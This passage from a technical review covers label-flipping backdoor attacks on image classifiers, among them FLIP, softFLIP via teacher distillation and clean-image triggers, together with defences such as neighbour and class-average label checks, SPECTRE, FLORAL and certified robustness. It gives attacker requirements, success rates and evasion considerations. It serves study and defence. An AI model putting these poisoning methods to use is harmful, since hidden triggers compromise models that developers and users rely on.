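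Attack success stays close to the share of trucks with a wrong label, as expected if the network memorises the flips and reproduces their frequency. The trigger probably adds little here, so these attacks resemble label flipping without a trigger. In the last row, every training truck has the label "deer", and the model loses about nine points of accuracy because it can no longer recognise trucks.

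The pixel trigger looks even weaker by this comparison. With 1,500 flips, FLIP's success was 29.9%, only seven points more than random flips achieved with the sinusoidal trigger. Many of those trucks might have been classified as deer without the three pixels. The clean-model floor doesn't measure this, because it comes from a model trained without flips. It would be better to test the attacked model on the same trucks with and without the trigger.

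FLIP can also attack every non-target class at once. Jha and colleagues added the sinusoidal trigger to images from all nine classes when training the experts, and 1,500 flips gave 95.6% success with 90.14% clean accuracy. With 500 flips, success was 58.1%, compared with 87.2% when FLIP attacked only trucks. Relabelling the images that overlap most with the trigger took 20,000 flips to reach 91.1% success, and clean accuracy fell to 56.5%.

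### Other networks and datasets

The attack works less well on some networks and datasets. With the sinusoidal trigger and 1,500 flips on CIFAR-10, its success rate was 99.8% on ResNet-32, but 82.4% on ResNet-18 and 69.5% on VGG-19, which are both larger. On CIFAR-100, which Jha and colleagues grouped into broad categories, the success rate was 95.2%. On Tiny-ImageNet, an attack meant to get tarantulas classified as alligators reached 56.0% with 500 flips and only 57.0% with 1,500. Each class has just 500 training images, so at least 1,000 of the 1,500 flips fell outside the source class, which may explain why the extra flips added so little.

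An attacker who guesses the wrong network can still succeed. Flips designed with ResNet-32 experts succeeded against ResNet-18 98.0% of the time, more often than flips designed for ResNet-18 itself. When the victim also used a different optimiser, success was 99.7%. Jha and colleagues take this as a sign that the useful flips depend mainly on the data and the trigger. Success fell to 40.2% when the victim trained only the last layer of a vision transformer pretrained on other images.

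Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, call FLIP highly sensitive to the victim's architecture. Across six datasets, they report that clean accuracy often fell by more than eight points when FLIP exceeded 50% success, and that FLIP failed on MNIST, Tiny-ImageNet and a dataset of traffic signs. They were comparing FLIP with their own competing method, but their setting was also harder, with all non-target classes as sources and a different network. Because these results disagree with the original ones, FLIP's strength outside its original experiments is uncertain.

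### How much of the data the attacker must see

To use FLIP, the attacker needs access to much of the training set. In the next table, the attacker designs the flips using a random part of CIFAR-10, while the victim trains on all of it.

| Share of training data the attacker sees | Success, 1,000 flips | Success, 1,500 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.7% | 21.8% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| 60% | 85.5% | 92.4% |
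| 80% | 96.6% | 98.5% |
| 100% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

With 20% of the data, FLIP did no better than relabelling random trucks (16.2% versus 23.0%), perhaps because that share contains only about 1,000 trucks, so the attacker can't be selective. A single crowd worker would therefore struggle to design the flips as well as apply them.

### What the reproduction found

Dey and Islam reproduced the sinusoidal attack in 2026 with nearly the same results. With 1,500 flips on ResNet-32, attack success was 99.73%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points over three seeds, and clean accuracy was 89.47%. They used the truck-to-deer labels that Jha and colleagues had released, so that result confirms only that those labels work on newly trained networks. They generated their own labels for three other class pairs, which tests whether FLIP can find equally good labels again. Attack success was 99.4% from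 car to truck, 94.4% from cat to dog, and about the same from dog to cat.

Dey and Islam did not reproduce the result for the patch trigger. Their attack success rate was 32.4%, compared with the published 99.9%, although clean accuracy was almost identical. But they put the patch in one corner, whereas Jha and colleagues put it in all four so that it would survive the random cropping of training images. If the labels were designed for four patches, the test image also contained only a quarter of the intended trigger. The 32.4% comes from a single run, and Dey and Islam draw no conclusions about defences from it.

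They also found that, of the 1,500 flips in the truck-to-deer attack, 1,297 were on trucks and 1,209 changed the label to "deer". The other 203 flips were on other classes, and 291 gave an image a wrong label other than "deer". FLIP ranks all training images together and lets each one take its own wrong class, so the flips don't need to share a source or a target. They concentrate on one pair of classes only because that helps the labels imitate the experts. An audit that looks for a single mislabelled class could therefore miss some of them.

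These counts suggest that a developer might notice the attack by checking accuracy for each class. If the network memorises the 1,297 mislabelled trucks and misclassifies ordinary test trucks at the same rate, it will get about 26% of them wrong, which would lower overall accuracy by 2.6 points. The actual losses were 2.5 points in the original experiment and 3.1 in the reproduction, so most of the damage may fall on trucks. The main results in both papers average over all classes, so they don't show whether it does. An attack with 300 flips would be harder to notice, since at most 6% of the trucks would have wrong labels.

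### Planting a trigger through a teacher

A teacher model can give the attacker finer control than a crowd worker has, because its labels can be probabilities. But an ordinary backdoor in the teacher doesn't pass to the student. Jha and colleagues trained a teacher on triggered images, and it reached 93.91% clean accuracy and 99.9% attack success. A student trained on the teacher's predictions for clean images reached 94.39% clean accuracy but only 0.2% attack success.

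The backdoor fails to transfer because a backdoored teacher behaves normally when the trigger is absent. It labels an ordinary truck "truck", so the student learns almost nothing about the trigger from the teacher's outputs on clean images. To pass on the backdoor, the attacker has to change those outputs too.

Jha and colleagues' softFLIP does this by keeping the soft labels from FLIP's matching step instead of rounding them. To limit the damage to clean accuracy, it mixes each one with the correct label. If $e_y$ is the correct label as a vector and $\tilde y$ the soft label from the matching step, the student trains on

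$$y_{\text{soft}}=\alpha\,e_y+(1-\alpha)\,\tilde y$$

where a higher $\alpha$ makes the label closer to correct. Suppose the matching step gives a truck 70% for "deer" and 30% for "truck". With $\alpha=0.8$, the student's label is 14% "deer" and 86% "truck".

The table shows results on ResNet-18 with the sinusoidal trigger. For comparison, FLIP with 1,500 flips reached 82.4% success and 92.17% clean accuracy on the same network.

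| Weight on the correct label | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 92.97% |
| 0.4 | 96.0% | 93.13% |
| 0.8 | 86.1% | 93.67% |
| 0.9 | 33.6% | 93.91% |

With a weight of 0.8, every label still gives the true class a probability of at least 80%. A developer who checked only the teacher's top prediction for each image would find no mistakes, yet the student would misclassify 86.1% of triggered trucks. The patch trigger was even easier to hide on ResNet-32, where a weight of 0.9 still gave 100% success. The pixel trigger was again less effective, with a success rate of at most 44.5%.

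The results show that suitable labels can plant the backdoor, but softFLIP designs those labels for particular training images. A malicious teacher would have to produce them for the same images, which is difficult if the attacker doesn't know what data the developer will use. Dey and Islam did not test distillation, so their reproduction doesn't cover softFLIP.

### Triggers that the images already contain

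An attacker can avoid FLIP's central difficulty by choosing a trigger that already appears in some training images. The attacker relabels those images as the target class, and the model learns from them to associate the trigger with that class. Researchers call these attacks, and sometimes FLIP, clean-image backdoors.

#### Combinations of objects

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) attacked models that list every object in a photograph. AI Singapore's *Clean-image Backdoor* explains that these models learn which objects tend to appear together, and that the attack teaches them a false association. The attacker studies the annotations to choose a combination of objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light, then changes the labels of images that contain all three. The changed labels can teach the model to miss the traffic light, report a truck that isn't there, or call the car a truck.

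Xu and colleagues repeated Chen and colleagues' attack on two versions of the Pascal VOC photograph dataset, changing the labels of 5% of the eligible images. It succeeded 87.5% and 85.2% of the time, with large variation between runs. Xu and colleagues' own attack succeeded less often, at 67.5% and 70.1%, but did less damage to ordinary predictions. Average precision, a common score for this task, was about two points lower overall with Chen and colleagues' attack, and 19 to 21 points lower for the source class.

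*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (Rong, Shen and colleagues, 2024) argues that this isn't a traditional backdoor, because the attacker can't turn a given photograph into a triggered one. By the test used for the dog on the striped rug, it counts as a backdoor if the attacker can stage the scene in front of a camera. The attack also doesn't carry over to models that give one label per image. Jha and colleagues point out that, for those models, it amounts to relabelling random source-class images, which is the weak baseline they compared with FLIP.

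#### A score for one corner

Rong and colleagues designed a trigger for single-label classifiers that an attacker can add to any image. They compute a score from the bottom-right corner, a square of three by three pixels on CIFAR-10:

$$g(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{a,b}K_{ab}\,x^{(i)}_{ab}$$

Here $x^{(i)}_{ab}$ is the brightness of colour channel $i$ at position $(a,b)$ in the square, and $K$ is a table of nine random weights. The attacker ranks the whole training set by this score and labels the top 5% as the target class. Some of these images already belong to that class. If a tenth do, about 4.5% of the training labels change. The rule is simple enough for a network to learn as a shortcut.

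He attacks a low-scoring test image by changing its corner pixels in proportion to $K$. This is the smallest change that raises the score by a given amount. On CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet, the attack succeeded 48.2% of the time. Images that scored above the threshold without any change triggered the backdoor 89.9% of the time. On a vision transformer, the figures were 39.1% and 62.7%. Fitting the weights to the data made the edited images more effective and the unedited ones less effective.

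Rong and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy from flipping more labels as quite slight. But if about 5% of test images also have a high corner score, and the model assigns 89.9% of the ones from other classes to the target class, these errors alone would lower accuracy by about four points. Natural triggers generally have this problem because ordinary test images can contain them. Random cropping could also weaken the attack by moving the corner, and Rong and colleagues acknowledge that more complicated image augmentation may disrupt it.

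#### Letting a generator find the trigger

Xu and colleagues reduce this cost by searching for a feature that is rare, easy to learn and unrelated to the classes. Their method, Generative Clean-Image Backdoors, trains three networks together. A generator $G$ redraws an image $x$ of class $y$ in one of two ways, depending on a random code $c$ that is 0 or 1. A recogniser $Q$ guesses the code from the redrawn image $\hat x=G(x,c,y)$, and a discriminator $D$ tries to tell redrawn images from real ones. The objective is

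$$\min_{G,Q}\max_D\ \mathbb E[\log D(x,y)]+\mathbb E[\log(1-D(\hat x,y))]-\lambda\,\mathbb E[\log Q(c\,|\,\hat x,y)]$$

The first two terms push the generator toward realistic images, so that the trigger resembles something in the data. The third pushes it to make the two versions easy to tell apart, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. All three networks receive the class label, which pushes the generator to use a difference within each class, such as the background colour, instead of turning a truck into a deer.

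The attacker then uses the recogniser to score the real training images outside the target class, and relabels those that look most like the $c=1$ version. At test time, the generator adds the trigger by redrawing the image with $c=1$. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues relabelled 0.5% of the non-target images, which is 225 labels, or 0.45% of the training set. They report attack success as 97.9% in one place and 100% in another, and clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Flipping 45 labels, or 0.1% of the non-target images, still gave 98.5% success. The same rate gave 45.9% on CIFAR-100.

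The method also needs less data than FLIP. With access to 10% of the training images, its success rate was 90.3% on CIFAR-10 and 68.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 20.4% and 1.3% for FLIP in the same tests. Success depends heavily on the search for a feature. When Xu and colleagues instead chose darkness as the trigger and relabelled the darkest 1% of CIFAR-10 images, the success rate was 42.9%. Removing the discriminator from the method lowered its success rate to 9.0%, probably because the generator learned to produce patterns that the recogniser detects but real images don't contain.

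A simple bound explains why a natural trigger can need so few flips. Let $\delta$ now be the share of images like the relabelled ones that the victim fails to assign to the target class. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between those images and the triggered test images, which is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions can give to any event. Then

$$\text{attack success rate}\ge 1-\delta-\varepsilon$$

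If the model learns the new label for 97% of images of the relabelled kind and the distance is 0.05, the attack succeeds at least 92% of the time. FLIP can't rely on this bound because its triggered images may look nothing like the ones it relabels.

### What each attacker must know and can choose

| Attack | What the attacker must know | Choice of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| FLIP | Most of the training images and their labels, but not the exact network | Any pattern in principle, though three pixels hardly worked |
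| Combination of objects | The training labels and which images contain the combination | Combinations that occur often enough in the data |
| Corner score | The training images, but not the network | A weighted pattern in one corner, within limits set by the data |
| Generated trigger | Some training images and their labels, and the true class of each test image | Found by the generator |

Of the four methods, only FLIP starts from a trigger the attacker has already chosen. This matters if the attacker needs the same pattern to work against several models or can't edit each test image individually. For an attacker who can process every test image, the generated trigger needs fewer flips and less of the training data. Only the combination of objects is easy to stage in front of a camera, because the other triggers require control over particular pixels.

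## Which defences find flipped labels or limit their effect?

A developer who suspects some training labels are wrong can delete suspicious examples, train so that each label has less influence, or use a classifier with a proven limit on the effect of a given number of flips. Deletion nearly eliminated a FLIP backdoor between two dissimilar classes but only partly removed one between similar classes. Researchers have tested most of the other defences only on triggerless flips, and the proofs cover fewer flips than many attacks use.

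### Two ways to check a label

The neighbour check compares an image's label with the labels of similar images. A network first extracts each image's features, and images with similar features count as neighbours. If $N_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of image $i$ and $\tilde y$ stands for the recorded labels, the score is the share of neighbours with a different label:

$$d(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_k(i)}\mathbf 1[\tilde y_j\neq\tilde y_i]$$

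Suppose 18 of a dog's 20 neighbours are labelled "dog" and two are labelled "cat". The dog scores 0.1 with its correct label and 0.9 if the attacker has relabelled it as a cat. Dey and Islam delete every image that scores above 0.5. Paudice and colleagues also use neighbours, but replace a suspicious label instead of deleting the image.

The class-average check compares an image with the average features of each class. Let $f_i$ be the features of image $i$, scaled to length 1, and $\mu_c$ the average for images labelled $c$. The score is

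$$p(i)=\max_c\, f_i\cdot\mu_c-f_i\cdot\mu_{\tilde y_i}$$

If a dog labelled "cat" has a similarity of 0.62 to the average dog and 0.55 to the average cat, its score is the difference, 0.07. An image that is closest to the average of the class it is labelled as scores zero, as about 92% of the CIFAR-10 training images did. Because flipped labels distort the averages, Dey and Islam drop the 20% of each class farthest from its average and compute the average again.

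### Where the features come from

Dey and Islam tested the same checks on features from different networks, using FLIP attacks that flipped 1,500 CIFAR-10 labels. They measured detection with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen flipped label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect check has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

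On dog-to-cat flips, the neighbour check had an AUROC of 0.546 with features from a model trained on the poisoned labels. It reached 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public network that learned from images without labels and that Dey and Islam did not train further. On average, a flipped label looked less suspicious than about 22,000 of the 48,500 correct labels with the poisoned model's features, and less suspicious than about 1,600 with DINOv2's.

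The poisoned model does badly because training moves the features of a dog mislabelled as a cat toward those of cats, until its neighbours are cats too. To rule out a weakness in the network itself, Dey and Islam trained it on correct labels, and the AUROC rose to 0.995. A developer could not use that version as a defence, because training it requires the correct labels.

Another common check looks for examples on which the trained model has a high loss. With the poisoned model, this check did better than the neighbour check, with an AUROC of 0.757 for dog to cat and 0.893 for truck to deer. But to catch 90% of the flips, a developer would also have to delete 29,393 correctly labelled images for dog to cat and 14,382 for truck to deer.

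DINOv2's features may suit CIFAR-10 unusually well. A classifier that labels each image by a vote among the images with the most similar DINOv2 features gets 96.3% of CIFAR-10 right, compared with 92.57% for the ResNet-32 that Dey and Islam trained on correct labels. A developer with access to DINOv2 might therefore do better to build the classifier on it. Medical scans or satellite images could be a harder test, since DINOv2 may not group them as well, but Dey and Islam did not try any.

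### SPECTRE and the search for outliers

Other defences use the poisoned model's features but look for unusual groups of images instead of comparing labels. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, published in 2018, observes that the examples with a given label form two groups, a large one with correct labels and a small one with wrong labels. If the groups' averages are far enough apart, the flipped examples stand out along the direction in which the features vary most.

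This fails if correct examples vary even more in some other direction. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, correct for that by estimating the mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ of the correct examples, using statistics that a minority of bad examples cannot distort much. They then rescale the features $h$ so that correct examples vary equally in every direction:

$$\tilde h=\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\hat\mu)$$

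*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives the outlier score as

$$\tau=\frac{\tilde h^{T}Q\,\tilde h}{\text{Tr}(Q)}$$

where the matrix $Q$ gives more weight to directions in which the rescaled features still vary too much.

Suppose the correctly labelled deer have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and that 10% of the images labelled "deer" are trucks that lie 6 units away in the second direction. The variance is 100 in the first direction and about 4.2 in the second, so a search for the direction with the largest variance picks the first and misses the trucks. Dividing each direction by the correctly labelled deer's standard deviation changes the variances to 1 and about 4.2, so the same search picks the direction that separates the trucks from the deer.

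Jha and colleagues recommend SPECTRE as a defence against FLIP, and Dey and Islam reproduced the defence's result on truck to deer fairly closely. But SPECTRE deletes many correctly labelled images. In that attack, 1,209 of the flipped images are labelled "deer", about a fifth of the images with that label. A developer who doesn't know the target class has to delete a fifth of every class to be sure of removing them. That deleted 10,000 images, 8,555 of them correctly labelled. The class-average check on DINOv2 features could catch 90% of the flips by deleting 1,419 images, only 69 of them correctly labelled.

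SPECTRE and the class-average check perform more similarly if the developer somehow knows the target class. When dog images were relabelled as cats, SPECTRE could use that knowledge to catch 83% of the flips while wrongly flagging 1,739 correctly labelled images. The class-average check caught 90% without that knowledge, while wrongly flagging 2,082.

Better features do not help every method. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and treats one as suspicious. In the dog-to-cat attack, its AUROC within the target class was 0.903 with the poisoned model's features but 0.122 with DINOv2's features. The method ignores labels and relies on groups that form when a model learns the backdoor, and DINOv2 never learned it.

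### What was left after retraining

Dey and Islam then deleted the suspicious images and trained a new model on the rest. The table gives averages over three training runs. The class-average check deleted the same number of images as the neighbour check would have at its 0.5 threshold, so the developer didn't need to know how many labels were wrong.

| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
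|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, no defence | 0 | 89.47% | 99.73% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94% | 0.97% |
| Truck to deer, class averages | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.20% |
| Dog to cat, no defence | 0 | 89.33% | 94.67% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12% | 51.30% |
| Dog to cat, class averages | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.30% |

On truck to deer, the class-average check reduced attack success almost to the clean-model rate of 0.1% and recovered most of the lost accuracy. On dog to cat, the model still classified about a quarter of triggered dog images as cats after the same check. The clean-model rate for that pair is 6.1%, so the remaining flips added about 18 percentage points, compared with 89 before the defence. SPECTRE left clean accuracy on dog to cat slightly lower than with no defence, because losing so much good data outweighed the benefit of removing bad labels.

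The class-average check also takes less compute than SPECTRE. Computing the DINOv2 features took 278 seconds, about 8% of the time needed to train the model once, and scoring all 50,000 images took less than a tenth of a second. SPECTRE requires a model already trained on the poisoned labels, so the developer has to train twice.

### Why similar classes are harder

Some dog images look so much like cats that most of their neighbours are cat images, so a neighbour check would not flag a "cat" label on them. Dey and Islam counted how many images would pass this check if the attacker relabelled only one image at a time. They found 265 among 5,000 dog images relabelled as cats, and none among truck images relabelled as deer.

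A flip can also escape detection when neighbouring images are mislabelled. The neighbour check caught 67.7% of the dog-to-cat flips and missed about 485. Only 265 dogs could have passed the check if their neighbours had been labelled correctly, and only 84 flips were on images that weren't dogs. More than 130 of the missed flips must therefore have passed because some of their neighbours had wrong labels too. Class averages are less sensitive to this, since a cluster of flips that outnumbers the correct labels around it is still a small part of the whole class.

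When the count was above zero, it did not predict the attack's success rate after the class-average defence. The count was 72 for car to truck, 82 for cat to dog and 265 for dog to cat, but the success rate was between 24.3% and 24.6% for all three. The count was zero for 29 of the 90 possible pairs. Dey and Islam trained models for only one of those, truck to deer, so the near-complete success on that pair may not be typical of dissimilar classes.

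### Better detection, worse protection

A check with a higher AUROC can leave more of the backdoor in place. The next table compares five checks on dog-to-cat flips, all of which used DINOv2 features and deleted the same number of images. The similarity check is a variant of the neighbour check that compares how close an image is to neighbours with its own label and to neighbours with a different label.

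Confident Learning, the method behind the CleanLab tool mentioned earlier, trains a classifier on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the rest, so that it never predicts a label it was trained on. It then flags labels that contradict the classifier's confident predictions.

| Check | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
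| Neighbours, by similarity | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Class averages | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Class averages, trimmed | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |

AUROC measures how a check ranks every pair of a flipped and a correct label, but the developer deletes only the most suspicious 5% or so of the images. Suppose 100 of 10,100 labels are wrong and the developer deletes 500 images. One check ranks 80 of the flips at the top and scatters the other 20 at random, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. Another ranks all 100 flips just below the 500 most suspicious correct labels, which gives 0.95. The developer removes at least 80 flips with the first check and none with the second, despite its higher AUROC.

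AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) describes the top of the list better. It is roughly the share of flipped labels among the images ranked at least as high as a given flip, averaged over all flips. Here it separates the class-average checks from the others. But Confident Learning and the neighbour check have almost the same AUPRC, and attack success still differed by 14 points between them. Attack success probably also depends on which flips a check misses, because some contribute more to the backdoor than others.

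The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Attack success after the trimmed class-average defence varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, about as much as the gap between the two class-average checks. The gap between those checks and Confident Learning is much too large to be due to chance. On truck to deer, attack success was 51.3% after Confident Learning and 0.2% after the trimmed class-average defence.

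Catching more flips may also stop reducing attack success at some point. In another experiment, with flips that were harder to detect, one check caught 45.0% of them and another caught 28.4%, but attack success after retraining differed by only about two percentage points. Attackers who know which check a developer uses can choose flips that it is less likely to catch.

### Training on deliberate flips

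A developer can also keep all the data and make the model less dependent on individual labels. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, do this by flipping more labels themselves during training. Their method, FLORAL, is designed for support vector machines with two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, that predict

$$f(x)=\text{sign}\Big(\sum_j\lambda_j y_j K(x,x_j)+b\Big)$$

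where $K$ measures the similarity of two examples and $\lambda_j$ is the weight of training example $j$. Examples with large weights determine the boundary between the classes.

In each round, FLORAL finds the examples with the largest weights, flips a random half of their labels and takes one training step on the result. The next round restores the original labels but keeps the new weights. A model trained this way cannot rely heavily on any one label. With two classes, flipping a wrong label corrects it, and Bal and colleagues report that FLORAL corrects 25% to 35% of the attacker's flips.

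The FLORAL paper tests its defence against triggerless label flips that aim to lower overall accuracy. On a small artificial dataset with two features and 15% of labels flipped, FLORAL finished with 91.7% accuracy and an ordinary SVM with 82.3%. With 25% flipped, FLORAL reached 76.8% and the SVM 71.7%. When the labels were correct, FLORAL was only slightly less accurate than the SVM (96.6% against 96.8%).

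The benefit was much smaller on IMDB, a dataset of positive and negative film reviews. Bal and colleagues flipped labels that strongly influenced RoBERTa, a language model, and trained the SVMs on RoBERTa's features. The table shows final accuracy.

| Method | Correct labels | 25% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 91.1% | 86.1% | 77.2% |
| Ordinary SVM | 91.1% | 88.9% | 85.8% |
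| FLORAL | 91.1% | 89.0% | 86.4% |
| SVM after neighbour relabelling | 91.1% | 87.7% | 70.6% |

With 40% of labels flipped, replacing RoBERTa's own classifier with an ordinary SVM gained nearly nine points, and FLORAL's adversarial training added only another half point. This is stronger evidence for using simple classifiers on good features than for adversarial training. If the features came from a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on correct labels, all the SVMs, including FLORAL, also had an advantage over RoBERTa's own classifier.

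The method of Paudice and colleagues, shown in the last row, did worse than no defence when many labels were wrong. It has the same weakness as the neighbour check, because a vote among neighbours can spread the attacker's labels once they form a local majority. On the artificial data, the method lowered accuracy from 96.8% to 88.1% even without an attack.

The amount of computation FLORAL needs grows quickly with the size of the dataset, because each step uses the similarity between every pair of training examples. CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, would require 2.5 billion similarity values. Bal and colleagues extend the method to several classes by training one classifier per class, but the experiments described here do not measure bias toward a target class or how often attacks with a trigger succeed.

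### When the plain average is safer

In federated learning, a robust rule such as the trimmed mean can limit each participant's influence. Peng, Li and colleagues show that such rules can do worse against label poisoning than a plain mean if honest participants have very different data (*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, 2024).

Suppose ten participants each hold images of a different class. The participant with cats pushes the cat score up, and the other nine push it down. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values tends to drop the cat participant's push, even though that participant is honest, so the model may never learn to recognise cats. A plain mean keeps that push, along with any poisoned update. However, changing labels can distort an update only by a limited amount, whereas an attacker who sends false updates can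 make them arbitrarily large.

Peng and colleagues express this as a limit on the error that remains after long training, measured by the squared gradient of the honest participants' loss. Let $\delta$ be the share of poisoned participants, $\xi$ the largest distance between an honest participant's gradient and the honest average, and $A$ the same distance for a poisoned participant. The limit for the plain mean is proportional to $\delta^2A^2$ and does not depend on $\xi$, while the limits for robust rules grow with $\xi^2$. When the participants' data differ enough, $A$ is at most of order $\xi$, which gives the limits below. The last two columns compare them with the plain mean, ignoring constant factors.

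| Rule | Limit on the error | Relative to the mean, 10% poisoned | Relative to the mean, 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| FABA, which discards outlying updates | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 2.0 | 100 |
| Centred clipping, which shortens outlying updates | $\delta\xi^2$ | 10 | 3.3 |

They also prove that in this case no rule can beat the plain mean by more than a constant factor without information about which participants are honest.

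In experiments by Peng and colleagues, the plain mean was the best rule only when each participant held a single class, which is a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten participants, one of them poisoned. The poisoned participant changed each label $b$ to $9-b$ or to the class to which the current model gave the lowest probability. When every participant had a similar mix of classes, the mean was clearly the worst rule for softmax regression and about as good as most others for neural networks. With moderately different mixes, FABA and LFighter were at least as good as the mean.

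That last case is unusual because the poisoned participant holds every training example of its class. No correct labels remain for that class, so the plain mean's advantage must come from classifying the other nine more accurately. The tests also measured overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether a rule would stop an attacker from pushing the model toward a chosen class.

The choice of rule should therefore depend on how much participants' data differ. Robust rules have little downside when the data are similar, but they can discard honest participants with rare data when the data differ widely. An attacker can still do harm under a robust rule by choosing new flips each round, as El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found.

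### Proving that a prediction will not change

Some classifiers come with a certificate, which guarantees that no set of up to $r$ label flips could change a particular prediction. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) obtain one by adding random flips of their own.

For two classes, imagine flipping every training label independently with probability $q$, training a classifier on the result and asking it to classify one image. Repeat this many times with new random flips, and let the majority decide. If an attacker changes a few labels beforehand, the random flips partly hide his changes, so the share of votes for each class can move only a little. Let $p$ be the winner's share of the votes. The prediction cannot change as long as the number of flips satisfies

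$$r\le\frac{\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\ln\big(q/(1-q)\big)}$$

If $q=0.3$ and "dog" beats "cat" with 99% of the votes, the numerator is $\ln(0.0396)\approx-3.23$ and the denominator is $2\times0.4\times\ln(3/7)\approx-0.68$. The ratio is 4.76, so flipping any four labels could not change the prediction. The developer computes this limit from the labels he has, so if at most four of them are wrong, the correct labels would have given him the same prediction.

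The next table shows how many flips the formula certifies for other values.

| Winner's share of votes | $q=0.1$ | $q=0.3$ | $q=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 99% | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| 99.9999% | 3 | 18 | 76 |

More random flips give a stronger guarantee for the same vote, but they also make the classifiers worse and the votes closer. The size of the training set does not appear in the formula, so more data helps only if it makes the vote more decisive. Rosenfeld and colleagues also describe a slower calculation that certifies about twice as many flips.

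Training thousands of classifiers for every prediction would be impractical. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid it by using a linear classifier fitted by least squares, which predicts class 1 when a weighted sum of the training labels,

$$\sum_i\alpha_i y_i$$

is at least $1/2$. The weights $\alpha_i$ depend on the images but not on the labels, so a standard inequality gives a lower limit on $p$ without training any extra classifiers. The time per prediction grows in proportion to the number of training examples.

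On CIFAR-10, the method classified half of the test images correctly and guaranteed that flipping up to 175 training labels, or 0.35% of them, would not change those predictions. On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, it correctly classified 81.3% of test images with the same guarantee for up to 23 flips. With that many flips, chosen separately for each test image, an attacker could change more than 99% of an undefended model's predictions. The method lowers ordinary accuracy, for example from 99.1% to 94.5% at telling handwritten 1s from 7s.

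In principle, these certificates also cover label-only backdoors, because an image with a trigger is just another input. They guarantee the prediction that a model trained on correct labels would make, so a trigger that fools such a model would still work. Rosenfeld and colleagues certified only ordinary test images, and predictions on triggered ones might be less secure. On most CIFAR-10 images, the method can certify against the 45 flips that were enough for Xu and colleagues' generated trigger, but not against FLIP's 1,000 or more.

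Partition-based voting gives a simpler guarantee that works with any classifier. The developer splits the training set into separate parts without looking at the labels, trains one classifier on each part and lets them vote. A flipped label affects only the classifier trained on its part, so each flip can change at most one vote. Suppose 250 classifiers, each trained on 200 CIFAR-10 images, cast 150 votes for "dog" and 60 for "cat". With 44 flips, "dog" would still win 106 to 104 at worst, but 45 could produce a tie.

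A unanimous vote among 250 classifiers would guarantee a prediction against only 124 flipped labels. Splitting the training data into more parts raises that limit but gives each classifier fewer labels to learn from, which lowers accuracy. The developer can recover some accuracy by first training a feature extractor on all the images without labels, since label flipping doesn't change the images. The limit fits the lethal dose conjecture described earlier, because each part must hold enough examples to learn from, and the vote can withstand at most half as many flips as there are parts.

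Both kinds of certificate can understate how many flips a model withstands. Exact certificates avoid this by determining whether any set of $r$ flips would change a prediction. Dey and Islam cite a method by Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) that produces exact certificates, but only for some neural network architectures.
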